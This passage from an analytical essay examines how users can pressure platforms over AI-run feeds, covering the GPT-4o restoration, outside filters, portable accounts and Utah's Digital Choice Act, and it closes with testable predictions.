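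The protesters could also name what they wanted back. GPT-4o was a fixed version of a model, and OpenAI could restore it because it still existed. An AI-run feed has no fixed version, because its model keeps learning from new posts and new behaviour, and agents may have changed the formula several times since a user last liked it. If a user wants last spring's feed back, nobody has kept it, and it would soon go stale if they had. The GPT-4o case therefore shows what users can win when they pay, can leave on their own and can name what they lost, and feeds meet none of these conditions.

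### Filters, portable accounts and cheaper complaints

AI could also strengthen users, mainly by giving them alternatives to the platform's ranking. A language model can apply an instruction such as "no diet videos, and friends first" to each post, regardless of what the platform's formula rewards. Piccardi and colleagues used a similar approach with hostile posts in an experiment on X.

An outside filter helps some users much more than others. Suppose one restores half of what a ranking change took away.

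| Group in the photo app | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Photographers | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Families | 0 | 0.5 |
| Teenagers | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occasional visitors | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The families gain the most. The visitors gain a little and no longer need to leave. The photographers lose because they can no longer win back the old feed by threatening to leave. With the filter they are better off staying, and the company knows it. A filter weakens protest in the same way an optional setting does.

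The company may tolerate a filter that leaves advertisements in place, because it loses little. It has a reason to block one that removes them, because a user with such a filter brings in no more advertising money than one who has left. Reddit's charges for outside apps in 2023 show how quickly a platform can do that. Filters that run in a web browser are hard to stop, but most people read their feeds in a phone app that the company controls.

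Portable accounts would change the threat to leave more directly. Suppose an assistant could carry a user's posts, history and settings to the rival, reducing the effort of moving from 0.5 to 0.1. She would then need about 39% of her contacts there to move, instead of 44%. If she could also read and answer her old contacts from the new platform, the most she could lose by leaving them behind would fall from 4 to 1, and the share she needed would fall to 5%. Keeping contacts matters far more than moving data. Bluesky's design lets people move an account to another provider and keep their followers, but only among services that use the same technical standard. In 2025 Utah passed the Digital Choice Act, which requires social media companies to let people move their data and to connect with other services. Few other places require as much.

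When complaining is easier, users can also learn more as a group. People who can't tell why their feeds have changed could ask an AI assistant to compare a thousand volunteers' feeds, then take the results to the company, a journalist or a regulator. The crypto posters on X had no such evidence. Collecting it would take volunteers, permission to copy their feeds and an organiser. So far, researchers have done this more than users have.

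### Predictions

The model and the cases suggest five predictions about feeds that AI systems run.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Users will win concessions on visible changes and rarely on gradual ones | A campaign that reverses a slow drift at the company's expense |
| Creators will lose influence where generated posts take up more viewing time | A platform full of generated posts that still gives in when creators threaten to leave |
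| Companies will answer complaints with personal controls more often than with changes to the formula | Published changes to the formula after many users make the same request |
| Complaints from people who go on to use the app less will have more effect than equally loud complaints from people who don't | Repeated concessions to groups whose use never changed, without pressure from advertisers or the law |
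| Platforms will give way more often where users can take their contacts with them | No difference between places that require this and places that don't |

X's repair in July 2026 seems to count against the first prediction, because the loss of friends' posts that it fixed had no announced launch date. But X gave up nothing to make the repair, and a drift in ranking that earns the company money would be a harder test.

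Testing the second and fourth predictions requires data that companies keep private, such as how much viewing time generated posts receive and who used the app less after complaining. Outsiders can test the third by comparing successive releases of X's published weights with what users were asking for in between. The fifth could be tested soonest, if Utah enforces its law and the same platforms still operate under different rules elsewhere. Even then, a company may prefer one ranking for the whole country, and the users of one small state would be unlikely to make it change.
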